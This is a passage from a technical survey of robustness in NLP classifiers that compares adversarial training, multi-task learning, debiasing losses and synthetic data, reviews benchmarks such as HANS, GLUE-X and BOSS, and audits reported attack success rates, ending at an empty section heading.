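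In *Targeted Adversarial Training for Natural Language Understanding*, Pereira, Liu and colleagues (2021) keep the ordinary loss and add a penalty for predictions that change under $\delta$. One training step of their method, TAT, goes as follows.

1. Add a little random noise $\delta$ to the word vectors.
2. Pick a wrong label, favouring those that the model currently confuses with the correct one. BERT, for instance, often labels MNLI pairs "neutral" when they aren't, so "neutral" comes up often.
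3. Move $\delta$ in the direction that makes the wrong label more probable, and trim any entry that exceeds $\epsilon$.
4. Update the weights to reduce the ordinary loss on $x$ plus the difference between the predictions for $x$ and $x+\delta$.

Training takes about twice as long as usual. In the table, BERT Base was trained only on MNLI. VAT is the same method without choosing a wrong label, and FreeLB is an older variant that usually needs more search steps. MedNLI contains medical text.

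| Training | MNLI | HANS | SNLI | SciTail | MedNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.5 | 55.4 | 80.1 | 77.3 | 43.2 |
| FreeLB | 85.4 | 62.0 | 80.5 | 78.6 | 56.8 |
| VAT | 85.5 | 62.5 | 80.8 | 78.5 | 58.1 |
| TAT | 86.2 | 65.8 | 81.0 | 78.8 | 60.6 |

Clean accuracy rose, so there was no trade-off between accuracy and robustness. The gains on SNLI and SciTail were at most 1.5 points, and those on MNLI itself were similar. MedNLI is the best evidence of robustness to a new source, since all three adversarial methods gained more than 13 points on it. The HANS result is harder to interpret. Tu and colleagues got ordinary BERT to 62.5% on HANS by training for 20 epochs, whereas Pereira and colleagues trained for at most six, so longer training might have closed much of the gap. Pereira and colleagues also do not report variation between runs, which is large on HANS.

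None of these tests involves edited text. The limit $\epsilon$ was 0.00001, far less than the distance between the vectors of two different words, so the classifier never trained on anything like a synonym or a typo. Results on AdvGLUE, the fixed set of adversarial examples, are accordingly mixed. Kim, Park and Kim (2025), in *IM-BERT*, list average accuracies of 35.1% for ordinary BERT, 37.6% for FreeLB and 30.2% for SMART, which uses the same kind of penalty as VAT. They took the figures for adversarial training from another paper, so small differences mean little, but there is no sign of a dependable benefit. Their remedy, which changes how BERT passes vectors from layer to layer, reached 41.2% without adversarial training.

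### Adversarial training in larger models

Training on attacked text avoids the mismatch between tiny vector changes and real edits to text. Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) did this in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* with classifiers of 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters, on tasks such as spam detection. Their main attack, GCG, uses gradients to choose ten tokens to append to a text. In each round, they attacked 200 more texts, added the attacked versions to a pool, and trained on 1,000 examples drawn from the pool and from clean data.

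After five rounds of adversarial training, the attack success rate had dropped from above 90% to below 20% on several tasks, and clean accuracy usually held steady or improved. Larger models were not reliably harder to attack. Before adversarial training, a spam classifier with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to attack than one with 124 million. Larger models needed fewer adversarial examples but more computing to reach the same robustness.

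Howe and colleagues then tested the classifiers against different attacks. Protection against GCG carried over at every model size to BEAST, a weaker attack that also appends tokens. When GCG inserted its tokens 90% of the way through a text instead of at the end, large spam classifiers kept most of their protection and small ones kept less, so larger models can evidently generalise a little further from the attacks they trained on. When GCG inserted its tokens at the beginning, no size was reliably protected.

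*Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin, 2026) compared training on vectors with training on text. The models in the study give texts a score instead of a label. One is a 3-billion-parameter reward model that scores a chatbot's answers. An attacker either edits a bad answer until it outscores a good one, or inserts an irrelevant sentence into a good answer and succeeds if the score rises. The table gives the average number of editing steps the attacker needed, counting failures as 512, and the success rate of inserted sentences.

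| Training | Steps, typos and moved words | Steps, plausible substitutions | Inserted sentence succeeds | Accuracy on unaltered answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 98 | 49 | 2.33% | 63.3 |
| Changes to word vectors | 148 | 66 | 1.99% | 63.3 |
| Typos and moved words | 256 | 71 | 1.79% | 63.0 |
| Inserted sentences | 163 | 74 | 0.03% | 63.4 |
| Combined | 276 | 83 | 0.03% | 62.9 |

The combined training, which also included gradient-guided token swaps, gave the broadest protection but lowered performance on unaltered answers by 0.4 points. Plausible substitutions still succeeded 97% of the time when many steps were allowed. Training on vectors helped against edits, though less than training on edits did.

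Protection against one kind of attack carried over to others less well in a model that ranks search results. Training it on typos raised the success rate of attacks that insert sentences from 21.1% to 23.0%. Training it on inserted sentences cut that rate to 0.2% but made typo attacks slightly easier. Tamber and colleagues found similar gaps often enough to conclude that defences against edits don't reliably protect against insertions, or vice versa.

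### Multi-task learning with a pre-training task

Adversarial training requires a guess about what an attacker will do. Another approach is to look for the kinds of ordinary text on which a classifier does worst. Kulkarni, Dery and colleagues (2023), in *Multitask Learning Can Improve Worst-Group Outcomes*, divide the test examples into groups and report the accuracy on the worst one:

$$\text{worst-group accuracy} = \min_{g}\; P\big[f(x)=y \mid (x,y)\in g\big]$$

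MNLI has six groups, each combining a label with the presence or absence of a negation word. A classifier that treats "not" as a sign of contradiction will do badly on entailment pairs that contain a negation. CivilComments, a dataset of online comments labelled toxic or not, has 16 overlapping groups based on the label and eight identities, such as "Muslim" or "female".

Their remedy adds a second task, predicting masked words in the training texts themselves. This is one of BERT's own pre-training tasks, so it requires no other dataset. The full loss is

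$$L = L_{\text{target}} + \alpha\, L_{\text{masked}} + \beta\,\big(\|h_{\text{target}}\|_1 + \|h_{\text{masked}}\|_1\big)$$

where each $h$ is the vector that the encoder passes to an output layer and $\|h\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute values of its entries. The last term limits how much the shared encoder can pass on.

A simple model shows why adding a reconstruction task might help. Suppose one feature is relevant to the label and another is a shortcut that varies less within each group, which makes a classifier more likely to rely on it. The model receives noisy copies of both features and must reconstruct the originals. For features with mean $\pm 1$, variance $\sigma^2$ and added noise of variance 1, the best weight is $(\sigma^2+1)/(\sigma^2+2)$. In the paper's simulation, this is 0.62 for the relevant feature ($\sigma^2=0.6$) and 0.52 for the shortcut ($\sigma^2=0.1$). Reconstruction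 therefore favours the relevant feature, but this matters only if the shared layer has too little capacity for both. In the simulation, adding the task raised worst-group accuracy from 64% to 94% under a tight capacity limit and lowered it from 48% to 0% under a loose one.

On real text the gains were smaller. These are worst-group accuracies for BERT Base:

| Method | CivilComments | MNLI |
|---|---|---|
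| Ordinary training | 61.3 | 67.6 |
| JTT | 67.8 | 67.5 |
| BR-DRO | 68.9 | 68.5 |
| Regularised multi-task learning | 68.2 | 69.7 |
| Group DRO | 69.9 | 78.0 |

JTT trains one model, then trains a second with extra weight on the examples the first got wrong. BR-DRO lets an adversary choose the weights, within limits. Group DRO directly minimises the loss of the worst group, but needs a group label for every training example. The other methods in the table used group labels only in the validation data, to pick the best version of the model.

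Whether the model is picked by its worst-group accuracy or its average accuracy matters more than the training method. On a 5% sample of CivilComments, picking by the worst group raised the worst-group accuracy of ordinary training from 51.6% to 67.4%. Regularised multi-task learning, picked the same way, reached 69.4%. Without any group labels, it scored 53.7% and multi-task learning without the extra penalty scored 58.3%, so it isn't clear that the penalty helps on text. The standard deviations between runs were 4 to 7 points.

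Without group labels, average accuracy on the sample rose slightly, from 83.9% to 84.4%. The gain in worst-group accuracy on the same sample nearly disappeared when the model had no pre-training (31.3%, against 31.1% for ordinary training). Kulkarni and colleagues didn't test edited text or new sources. MNLI's groups are defined by negation words, so it would be useful to know whether the method helps with irrelevant negations like those that misled the stance classifiers.

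### Unlabelled data for a new source

Added data can also prepare a model for text from a different source. In *Distilling Robustness into Natural Language Inference Models with Domain-Targeted Augmentation*, Stacey and Rei (2023) tried to improve how models trained on SNLI's captions perform on MNLI. They asked GPT-3, a large language model, for sentences in the style of four MNLI genres, such as popular magazine articles, and then for hypotheses to go with them. A teacher model fine-tuned on SNLI assigned label probabilities to each of the resulting 47,955 pairs, and a smaller student model learned to match those probabilities.

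Another remedy tried was to repeat minority examples during distillation, identified as the training pairs that the student got wrong. The table shows results for TinyBERT, a student with 4.4 million parameters. SNLI-hard consists of SNLI test pairs whose label is hard to guess from the hypothesis alone. The generated data targeted four of the five genres in the "matched" MNLI set and none of those in the "mismatched" set.

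| Training | SNLI | SNLI-hard | MNLI matched | MNLI mismatched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 78.3 | 57.0 | 54.2 | 55.5 |
| Generated pairs with GPT-3's labels | 78.2 | 56.7 | 45.6 | 46.5 |
| Distillation only | 80.3 | 60.0 | 55.8 | 57.7 |
| Distillation, generated pairs | 80.5 | 60.3 | 57.2 | 59.9 |
| Distillation, repeated minority examples | 80.3 | 65.9 | 54.1 | 55.9 |
| Distillation, both | 80.4 | 66.0 | 56.5 | 59.0 |

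The generated pairs helped on genres they didn't imitate, but barely changed SNLI-hard. Repeating minority examples did the opposite, gaining 5.9 points on SNLI-hard and losing nearly 2 on MNLI. Using both kept most of each gain. Clean accuracy hardly moved, even in the run with GPT-3's labels, which lost 9 points on MNLI, so a developer who checked only clean accuracy would have missed that loss.

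The benefit shrinks with a stronger encoder. When both teacher and student were DeBERTa models, the generated pairs added only about 0.4 points on each MNLI set.

Stacey and Rei also generated 4,695 pairs to counter the word-overlap shortcut. Using these pairs and several teachers, a student trained on MNLI reached 65.1% accuracy on HANS, compared with 61.8% after distillation from one teacher without the pairs, and its clean accuracy did not fall. Distilling on the new pairs alone raised HANS accuracy to 68.3% but lowered MNLI accuracy from 84.1% to 81.6%. The HANS-like pairs that McCoy and colleagues added had a much larger effect, but they came from the test's own templates.

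### Does synthetic data strengthen a shortcut?

A language model trained on MNLI may reproduce the dataset's shortcuts when it writes new examples. In *Does Training on Synthetic Data Make Models Less Robust?*, Zhang and Pavlick (2025) expected classifiers trained on such examples to improve on MNLI and get worse on HANS. They fine-tuned one copy of the 7-billion-parameter Llama-2 to write MNLI-like pairs. They trained other copies as classifiers, first on between zero and 391,722 real MNLI pairs and then on up to 73,080 synthetic ones.

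Of the six starting points, only the classifier first trained on 20,000 real pairs clearly showed the expected pattern. HANS accuracy also fell for the classifier that had seen all of MNLI, but not steadily as the synthetic data increased. In most settings, extra real data raised HANS accuracy more than the same amount of synthetic data, or lowered it less. The researchers then built a deliberately biased set in which every entailment pair had full word overlap and no other pair did. With this set, accuracy on HANS's non-entailment pairs for lexical overlap fell towards zero, which showed that the experiment could detect a strengthened shortcut.

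Their counts suggest an explanation. Full overlap was more common in the synthetic pairs than in MNLI, but so were the exceptions:

| | MNLI | Synthetic |
|---|---|---|
| Entailment pairs with full overlap | 1.64% | 3.85% |
| Share of full-overlap pairs labelled entailment | 90% | 92% |
| Exceptions as a share of all pairs | 0.06% | 0.12% |

The shortcut was only slightly more reliable in the synthetic data, and exceptions to it appeared about twice as often in training. If minority examples drive performance on HANS, as Tu and colleagues found, these two changes would partly offset each other. Another generator or shortcut could give a different balance, so this doesn't show that synthetic data is safe in general.

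### Debiasing losses

A debiasing loss reduces the influence of training examples that a shortcut already solves. Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer (2019), in *Don't Take the Easy Way Out*, first train a deliberately limited "bias-only" model. To prepare for HANS, they used a linear classifier that saw only features of word overlap, such as the percentage of hypothesis words that occur in the premise. They then train the main classifier in combination with it. If the bias-only model gives the labels probabilities $b$ and the main classifier gives them $p$, the combined prediction is

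$$\hat p = \mathrm{softmax}(\log p + \log b)$$

A "product of experts" multiplies the two models' probabilities for each label and rescales the results to sum to one. The training loss depends on this combined distribution, $\hat p$, but after training the main classifier makes predictions alone.

Suppose a pair has full word overlap, and the bias-only model gives entailment a probability of 0.90 and each of the other two labels 0.05. The main classifier hasn't learned anything yet, so it gives each label one third. The combined prediction is then the same as the bias-only model's.

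| Correct label | Combined probability of that label | Loss | Push on the main classifier | Push in ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | 0.90 | 0.11 | 0.10 | 0.67 |
| Neutral | 0.05 | 3.00 | 0.95 | 0.67 |

The "push" is the size of the gradient on the main classifier's score for the correct label, which is one minus the probability in the loss. In ordinary training, the typical example and the exception have the same push. Here the exception's push is 9.5 times as large as the typical example's. The main classifier must rate neutral more than 18 times as probable as entailment for the combined prediction to favour neutral, and it can't do this by counting shared words.

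With BERT Base, the results were:

| Training | MNLI | HANS |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.2 | 62.4 |
| Product of experts | 83.0 | 67.9 |
| Reweighting | 83.5 | 69.2 |

Reweighting, the simpler method, multiplies the loss on each example by one minus the probability that the bias-only model assigns to the correct label. Both methods lowered clean accuracy by about a point and raised accuracy on HANS by 5.5 to 6.8 points. Tu and colleagues got almost the same tradeoff from multi-task learning, without a model of the shortcut. Clark and colleagues noticed high variance between runs, so the ranking of the two debiasing methods is uncertain.

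The product form depends on a bias-only model that captures the shortcut to be removed. *Unlearn Dataset Bias in Natural Language Inference by Fitting the Residual* (2019) reports the best results on HANS with a bias-only model built from word-overlap features. A bias-only model given only the hypothesis helped less, because it could not measure word overlap with the premise. The formula also assumes that the shortcut is independent of the rest of the text given the label. Clark and colleagues deliberately broke this assumption by adding a token that revealed when the shortcut was unreliable. The main classifier then overcorrected, giving the label suggested by the shortcut an average probability of 22.5% when an unbiased model would have given 33%.

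*Learning from others' mistakes* (2020) replaces the hand-built model with a weak one that learns whatever patterns are easiest. This still improved results on HANS but slightly reduced clean accuracy. Adding the ordinary training loss back in recovered some of that accuracy but reduced the gain on HANS. Debiasing can also be combined with added data. In *Generating Data to Mitigate Spurious Correlations in Natural Language Inference Datasets* (2022), generated examples improved a product-of-experts BERT model's results on HANS by a further 5.3%.

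### Beyond the targeted shortcut

Many debiasing studies can't show whether their gains extend to other failures. *Mind the Trade-off* (2020), for example, tested each model only on the challenge set for the shortcut it was meant to avoid. *Mitigating Shortcut Learning with InterpoLated Learning* (Korakakis, Vlachos and Weller, 2025) ran a broader comparison using BERT Base. Its reported figures are averages over MNLI, QQP and the fact-checking dataset FEVER, with five seeds each.

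| Method | Clean | Challenge sets | Stress tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 87.8 | 50.7 | 63.1 |
| Product of experts | 86.5 | 61.0 | 63.1 |
| Confidence regularisation | 87.2 | 62.3 | 63.9 |
| Group DRO | 87.1 | 63.2 | 64.7 |
| InterpoLL | 87.4 | 67.1 | 68.9 |

Product of experts improved scores by 10.3 points on the challenge sets but did not improve them on the stress tests. It doesn't seem to help with new sources either. In results collected by Stacey and Rei, a product-of-experts model trained on SNLI scored 0.6 points below its baseline on MNLI. Confidence regularisation, the method from *Mind the Trade-off*, discourages high confidence on examples that a model can solve using the shortcut. It preserved more clean accuracy than product of experts but did little better on the stress tests.

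InterpoLL is the method that Korakakis and colleagues propose. A small model first divides the training data into examples it gets right and examples it gets wrong. During training, the method blends the encoder's vector for each "right" example with that of a "wrong" example that has the same label:

$$z = (1-\lambda)\,h(x_{\text{right}}) + \lambda\,h(x_{\text{wrong}}), \qquad 0 \le \lambda \le 0.5$$

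InterpoLL weakens the shortcut without anyone having to identify it. It gained 5.8 points on the stress tests, and on a collection of test sets from new sources it raised the average from 69.3% to 72.4%, while the other three methods tested there gained at most 0.6 points. It also raised the scores of T5-3B, a model with 3 billion parameters, from 78.9% to 84.5% on HANS and from 51.2% to 65.1% on PAWS.

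These are the broadest gains of any remedy here, but some of the paper's supporting figures look wrong. In a test of how easily shortcuts can be read from the encoder's vectors, product of experts and JTT have identical scores and standard deviations for all three shortcuts. In another test, mislabelling 5% of the training examples cuts ordinary BERT's accuracy on MNLI from 84.9% to 41.8%, although BERT coped with far more wrong labels in Mishra and colleagues' sentiment experiments. The main results may well be sound, but they need to be independently replicated.

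## Comparisons across many models and test sets

Most of the results from Korakakis and colleagues, and from many of the other trials, come from one encoder, BERT Base. A gain for BERT on one challenge set may not hold for a larger model or a different test. Gupta and colleagues therefore read 177 papers from 2020 to 2022 and listed the training and test sets used to study robustness. They kept the training sets that appeared in at least four papers, which left 101 pairs of a training set and a test set.

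They fine-tuned 19 models from five families (RoBERTa, DeBERTa, GPT-2, OPT and T5), ranging from T5-Small, with 60 million parameters, to OPT-13B, with about 13 billion. They repeated each run with three random seeds unless the model was too big for one graphics processor. Only T5's pre-training included labelled tasks as well as unlabelled text, so T5 is a product of multi-task learning.

### Changes of source that no longer matter

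In 14 of the 101 pairs, at least one model met Gupta and colleagues' standard of over 90% clean accuracy and a loss of at most 3 points. After training on SST-2, for example, T5-11B scored 96.0% on SST-2 and 97.5% on Yelp reviews. In most of these pairs, a fairly small model met the standard. One of the 14 barely involves a change of source, because SST-2's sentences come from the Rotten Tomatoes collection, on which GPT-2 scored 90.2% after training on SST-2.

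Models trained on MNLI now also do well on SNLI, a transfer that was difficult for Williams and colleagues in 2017. A new method can therefore improve transfer between these two datasets very little.

Models still failed on most other pairs, including almost all of those for paraphrase identification and for checking claims against evidence. MNLI models also did badly on DNLI, a set of NLI pairs drawn from dialogue. Gupta and colleagues recommend DNLI for future work because it is still difficult.

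### Challenge sets that are still hard

For the challenge sets, Gupta and colleagues considered only models with at least 85% clean accuracy, since nobody would deploy a less accurate one. The table gives the best score among these models and the drop from that model's clean accuracy. A negative drop means the model did better on the challenge set.

| Challenge set | Best accuracy | Fall from clean accuracy |
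|---|---|---|
| IMDb contrast set, edited reviews | 95.7 | 0.3 |
| Breaking NLI (one word replaced) | 97.9 | −6.7 |
| HANS, lexical overlap | 98.9 | −6.8 |
| HANS, constituent | 71.2 | 21.1 |
| HANS, subsequence | 70.3 | 21.9 |
| SNLI-hard | 85.5 | 6.6 |
| ANLI, round 1 | 66.0 | 26.1 |
| ANLI, round 3 | 49.6 | 42.5 |
| PAWS (Quora pairs) | 50.9 | 42.2 |

ANLI contains NLI pairs that people wrote in three rounds to fool the best models of the time. Each row shows the best of many models, so any one model would do worse overall.

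The sentiment classifiers passed their tests. Results on HANS varied with the shortcut being tested, as in 2020. On the constituent and subsequence parts, the best scores were only 1.2 and 6.4 points above those of Tu and colleagues' RoBERTa Base, although some of the models were about a hundred times larger. However, Gupta and colleagues trained for only three epochs, and longer training might have helped, as it did for Tu and colleagues' BERT. On PAWS, the best model still scored lower than a classifier that labels every pair "not a paraphrase".

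Better training data may improve robustness more than a larger model does. Gupta and colleagues also fine-tuned T5-11B on WANLI, an NLI dataset created jointly by crowdworkers and a language model, and found no serious loss on any part of HANS or on SNLI-hard. But the model's clean accuracy on WANLI was only 78.3%. They judged robustness by the difference between clean accuracy and accuracy on the challenge set, and a small difference is easier to achieve when clean accuracy is lower.

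### Simple skills

All 19 models scored above 89% on QQP, but their scores differed much more on CheckList's 53 small tests for the same task, recognising duplicate questions. OPT-125M averaged only 51% on these tests. Every model scored above 95% on fewer than 45% of the tests and below 60% on between 15% and 35% of them. On seven tests, covering five abilities, no model exceeded 60%.

Larger models were generally better, and T5's two largest versions clearly beat its smaller ones. But the improvement levelled off within each family, and on several tests accuracy fell by 10 points or more from one size to the next. When a model passed a test, often every other size in its family passed it too, so those passes can't be attributed to scaling.

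Gupta and colleagues then fine-tuned two newer 13-billion-parameter models, LLaMA-2 and its instruction-tuned version, TüLU-2, on QQP. Neither did better than T5-11B. This is weak evidence that instruction tuning before fine-tuning doesn't supply the missing skills.

### GLUE-X

Benchmarks that combine several tasks give a broader average. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *GLUE-X*, kept the training data for eight GLUE tasks and added 15 test sets from other sources. They fine-tuned 19 models, and the average model lost about 20% of its GLUE score. The best, ELECTRA Large, fell from 89.2 to 74.6, a relative drop of 16%. People who had seen instructions and a few examples from the original source fell from 87.1 to 80.1, or about 8%. (The introduction to the paper gives 81.3 for people, but their eight task scores average 80.1.)

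Grammatical acceptability accounts for much of the difference in overall score between people and ELECTRA. People scored 59.0 on this task and ELECTRA 37.9, on a correlation scale that isn't comparable with accuracy. Leaving the task out reduces the overall difference from 5.5 points to 3.3. ELECTRA scored higher than people on sentiment and sentence similarity.

The choice of test sets matters within a task too. GLUE-X tests MNLI models on a second part of MNLI, on SNLI and on SICK, an older set of sentence pairs. Gupta and colleagues consider the first two solved. If a model gets about 90% on both, an average of 77% over the three sets implies a score of only about 51% on SICK, and most of the apparent weakness would come from that dataset.

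Yang and colleagues found that the type of model affected robustness more than its size did. T5's relative drop was 17.0% for the large version, 18.5% for the base version and 18.6% for the small one, though the large version is twelve times the size of the small one. ALBERT, with 12 million parameters, scored 65.3 on the new sources, while DistilBERT, with 66 million, scored 61.9.

They also tried Kumar and colleagues' proposal to train the output layer before fine-tuning the whole model. With RoBERTa Base on MNLI, this slightly improved accuracy on new sources. Training only the output layer gave low accuracy on both familiar and new sources, although it had beaten full fine-tuning on most new sources in Kumar and colleagues' image experiments. A frozen text encoder apparently lacks some features that NLI requires, so preserving its features is less useful.

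Models with good accuracy on a new source didn't necessarily rely on the words people consider important. Annotators marked the words that justified each review's label, and the researchers compared these with the words that most affected each model's prediction. RoBERTa Large had the lowest overlap of all 19 models, with an F1 score of 11.5, although it ranked third on GLUE-X. The highest overlap was only 20.5, so the scores may reflect the method for finding influential words as much as the models.

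### BOSS

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2023) thought that earlier test sets were often too easy. Their paper, *Revisiting Out-of-distribution Robustness in NLP*, introduces BOSS, a benchmark with five tasks, including sentiment, toxicity and NLI. Each task has one training source and three test sets, chosen to differ clearly from the training source and from each other, and to be hard for models trained on that source. This makes BOSS good at revealing weaknesses, but its average drop in performance is larger than a typical change of source would cause.

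They looked at how accuracy on a new source changes as clean accuracy improves, and found three patterns:

- In some pairs, the two rise together in a straight line.
- In others, accuracy on the new source rises slowly up to a turning point and then much faster.
- In NLI, it often falls before it rises, which gives a V-shaped curve.

They suggest that moderately good NLI models get better at using word overlap, which makes them worse elsewhere, and that only stronger models get past this stage. Tu and colleagues saw a similar pattern within a single training run, where BERT learned the typical MNLI pairs long before the exceptions. A V-shaped curve could also explain why one study finds that better training improves robustness and another finds the reverse, if their models lie on different sides of the turning point.

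In one pair, the better a model did on Civil Comments, the worse it did on AdvCivil, an adversarial set of comments. Yuan and colleagues attribute this to shortcuts, but the mix of labels is another possible cause. T0-3B, which they used without fine-tuning, scored 10.6% on Civil Comments and 80.9% on AdvCivil. A model that labelled nearly everything toxic would get about the same scores if most of AdvCivil is toxic and most of Civil Comments isn't. In that case, any model that becomes less likely to answer "toxic" will gain on Civil Comments and lose on AdvCivil.

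BOSS also tested five general-purpose methods for improving robustness, and ordinary fine-tuning compared well with them. Adversarial training with FreeLB was the only method that helped on more than half of the datasets. For T5 Base models trained on MNLI, it left accuracy on ANLI at 36% and raised accuracy on WANLI from 63.3% to 63.6%. Randomly editing the words of training examples cut clean accuracy in NLI from 89.4% to 65.6%, probably because deleting or moving a word can change whether one sentence follows from another.

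### Does success on one test predict success on another?

An average over many tests is most useful if the tests measure something in common. Boglioni and colleagues examined this with NLI models from two families, OPT (2.7 to 30 billion parameters) and the more recent OLMo2 (7 to 32 billion). They fine-tuned each on at most 128 examples from MNLI or SNLI. The table compares the largest model of each family after training on MNLI. All the tests have two labels, so random guessing gives 50% accuracy.

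| Test set | OPT 30B | OLMo2 32B |
|---|---|---|
| MNLI (training source) | 89.0 | 87.4 |
| SNLI | 86.8 | 81.8 |
| SciTail | 74.7 | 53.7 |
| RTE | 71.2 | 69.2 |
| HANS | 59.3 | 61.5 |
| WNLI | 50.7 | 68.2 |
| ANLI | 53.0 | 68.3 |
| PAWS | 48.6 | 66.9 |

OPT and OLMo2 have similar clean accuracy. OPT is 21 points more robust than OLMo2 on SciTail but 18 points less robust on PAWS, so a comparison on only one of these datasets would favor a different model depending on which was used.

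To study the relation between tests more closely, the researchers measured every model repeatedly during fine-tuning. Scores on any two tests tend to rise together simply because the model is learning the task, so they removed the effect of clean accuracy. Let $s_t$ be the clean accuracy at checkpoint $t$ and $s_t^d$ the accuracy on test set $d$. They fitted a curve $f^d$ that predicts the second from the first, and kept what it failed to predict:

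$$e_t^d = s_t^d - f^d(s_t)$$

The partial correlation between test sets $d_1$ and $d_2$ is the ordinary correlation between their leftovers:

$$\rho^{d_1,d_2} = \mathrm{corr}\big(e^{d_1}, e^{d_2}\big)$$

Suppose that at one checkpoint the curves predict 60% on HANS and 55% on PAWS, and the model scores 66% and 52%. The residuals are $+6$ and $-3$ points. If the two residuals usually have opposite signs across checkpoints, the partial correlation is negative, and checkpoints that do better than predicted on HANS tend to do worse than predicted on PAWS.

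Boglioni and colleagues found no stable pattern in the partial correlations for NLI, most of which would be positive if robustness were a single quality. The sign often depended on the model, and neither larger models nor a different training set made the correlations stronger or more consistent.

Some of this instability may be noise. Each model had only three training runs, and neighbouring checkpoints of one run resemble each other, so there were fewer independent measurements than checkpoints. Some runs also went badly. OLMo2 13B averaged only 61.2% on MNLI itself, well below the smaller 7B version, so its leftovers are weak evidence about successful classifiers. But noise can't easily explain differences of around 20 points in opposite directions between two models with similar clean accuracy. A claim that multi-task learning makes NLI classifiers "more robust" therefore needs support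 from several test sets, not just HANS.

### An audit of adversarial attacks

A different problem with attack success rates is that the edits may change the correct label. Morris and colleagues showed that success rates drop under stricter checks. Gupta and colleagues later asked whether a simple filter could catch the edits before they reached the classifier.

They tested all 19 models against five attacks on MNLI and AG News, a dataset for sorting news stories by topic. TextFooler and PWWS replace words with synonyms. BAE substitutes or inserts words generated by a language model, DeepWordBug changes characters, and TextBugger changes both words and characters. For the filter, they trained a BERT model to distinguish ordinary training examples from versions altered by TextFooler.

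An attack then had to meet three conditions to count as a success. It had to change a correct prediction, leave the true label unchanged and get past the filter:

$$s_{\text{corrected}} = \frac{\text{number of attacks that meet all three conditions}}{\text{number of examples the classifier first got right}}$$

A filter that rejected every text would reduce this rate to zero, so they also counted how often the filter they tested rejected unaltered text. It rejected 6.6% of unaltered MNLI examples and 0.8% of AG News stories.

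The corrected rates were much lower. TextFooler's success rate against GPT-2 XL on MNLI fell from 94.9% to 6%, an extreme case because the filter had trained on TextFooler's edits. The filter had not trained on DeepWordBug's edits, and DeepWordBug's success rate on MNLI fell the least of the five attacks, but still by 51.5 points. On AG News it fell by 20.3 points.

Changed labels explain part of this. On MNLI, an average of about 40% of the edits from TextFooler, TextBugger and PWWS changed the true label, and BAE's edits did so more often. The rates were lower on AG News, between 11% and 32%, probably because replacing one word can turn entailment into contradiction but seldom turns a sports story into a business story.

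GPT-4 judged these labels on 100 examples from each dataset, with an estimated error rate of 10% to 20%. One of the researchers labelled some of the altered texts by hand and agreed with GPT-4 on 80.0% of TextFooler's MNLI edits and 98.9% of its AG News edits. These figures exclude texts that the researcher couldn't label, which made up 35% of TextFooler's MNLI edits.

GPT-4's errors probably inflate the 40%, because most of the edits left the label alone, and any mistake on one of those counts as a changed label. Let $p$ be the true share of edits that change the label and $\epsilon$ the error rate, and suppose that GPT-4 picks either of the two wrong NLI labels equally often. The measured share is then

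$$m = (1-p)\,\epsilon + p\left(1 - \frac{\epsilon}{2}\right)$$

With $m = 0.4$, the true share is about 35% if GPT-4 errs 10% of the time and about 29% if it errs 20% of the time. Both shares are still far too high for an attack that is supposed to preserve meaning.

The filter explains most of the rest of the drop. If 94.9% of attacks fool GPT-2 XL and 40% of those change the label, about 57% remain, so the filter must have caught roughly nine in ten of these to bring the rate down to 6%. GPT-2 XL is therefore not robust to TextFooler, but the filter in front of it recognises TextFooler's style. The attacks searched only for edits that fooled the classifier. An attacker who knew about the filter could search for edits that fool the classifier and also pass the filter. BAE's edits often passed the filter even without such a search.

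The audit casts less doubt on comparisons between training methods than on the success rates themselves. When Turbal and colleagues found that intermediate fine-tuning raised attack success, both sets of classifiers faced the same attacks, and label-changing edits presumably inflated both rates, though perhaps not equally. An attack must replace more words when a classifier resists the first few edits, which makes it more likely to change the text's correct label. More of the "successes" against the sturdier classifier would then be false, and the true difference would be larger than reported.

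### Instruction tuning as multi-task learning at scale

Instruction-tuned models train on hundreds or thousands of tasks and answer in words, with no separate output layer for each task. If variety in the training tasks produces robustness, these models should be robust.

Gupta and colleagues tested the 11-billion-parameter Flan-T5 on contrast sets. It had been tuned on the training data for all but one of the datasets. On every dataset, the share of contrast sets it got entirely right was much lower than its score on the original examples. It was much more consistent than the 2020 models on IMDb and three of the reading and reasoning datasets, but not on two others, BoolQ and DROP, despite scoring higher on the original examples. Asking it to reason step by step didn't improve consistency on any dataset. TüLU-2 and a chat version of LLaMA-2, both with 13 billion parameters, were less consistent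 on average.

Training on very many tasks, including the target task, evidently doesn't remove reliance on shortcuts. The comparison can't show whether such training reduces it, because Gupta and colleagues did not use the same contrast sets to test a T5-11B without instruction tuning.

BOSS compares models that learned the task in different ways. In the table, the T5 models were fine-tuned on Amazon reviews for sentiment and on MNLI for NLI. T0-3B, a relative of T5 tuned on many prompted tasks, received only an instruction. GPT-3.5 Turbo received an instruction and a few examples from the training source.

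| Test set | T5 Base, fine-tuned | T5-3B, fine-tuned | T0-3B, instruction only | GPT-3.5 Turbo, with examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon (training source) | 90.9 | 90.6 | 88.3 | 87.8 |
| DynaSent | 47.4 | 51.1 | 43.8 | 77.2 |
| SemEval | 49.9 | 50.9 | 41.1 | 65.3 |
| SST | 75.2 | 74.1 | 58.8 | 75.1 |
| MNLI (training source) | 89.4 | 90.6 | 44.5 | 68.1 |
| ANLI | 36.2 | 46.0 | 35.0 | 49.5 |
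| ContractNLI | 37.1 | 44.6 | 46.3 | 49.6 |
| WANLI | 63.3 | 65.2 | 39.8 | 49.5 |

Yuan and colleagues concluded that fine-tuned models do better on familiar sources and large language models usually do better on new ones. The sentiment results fit this conclusion well, but the NLI results depend on which large language model is compared. Averaged over the three new sources, fine-tuned T5-3B scores 51.9%, GPT-3.5 Turbo 49.5%, and text-davinci-003, an earlier OpenAI model, 53.2%.

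The size of the drop in accuracy can be misleading. T0-3B's NLI accuracy fell by only about 4 points between MNLI and the new sources, far less than that of any fine-tuned model, because it was already very low on MNLI. T0-3B did worse than T5-3B on all but one of the new sources, so broad multi-task training without examples of the target task was less effective than fine-tuning. GPT-3.5's advantage in sentiment analysis may be due more to its size and pre-training than to its instruction tuning.

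### Chat models and damaged instructions

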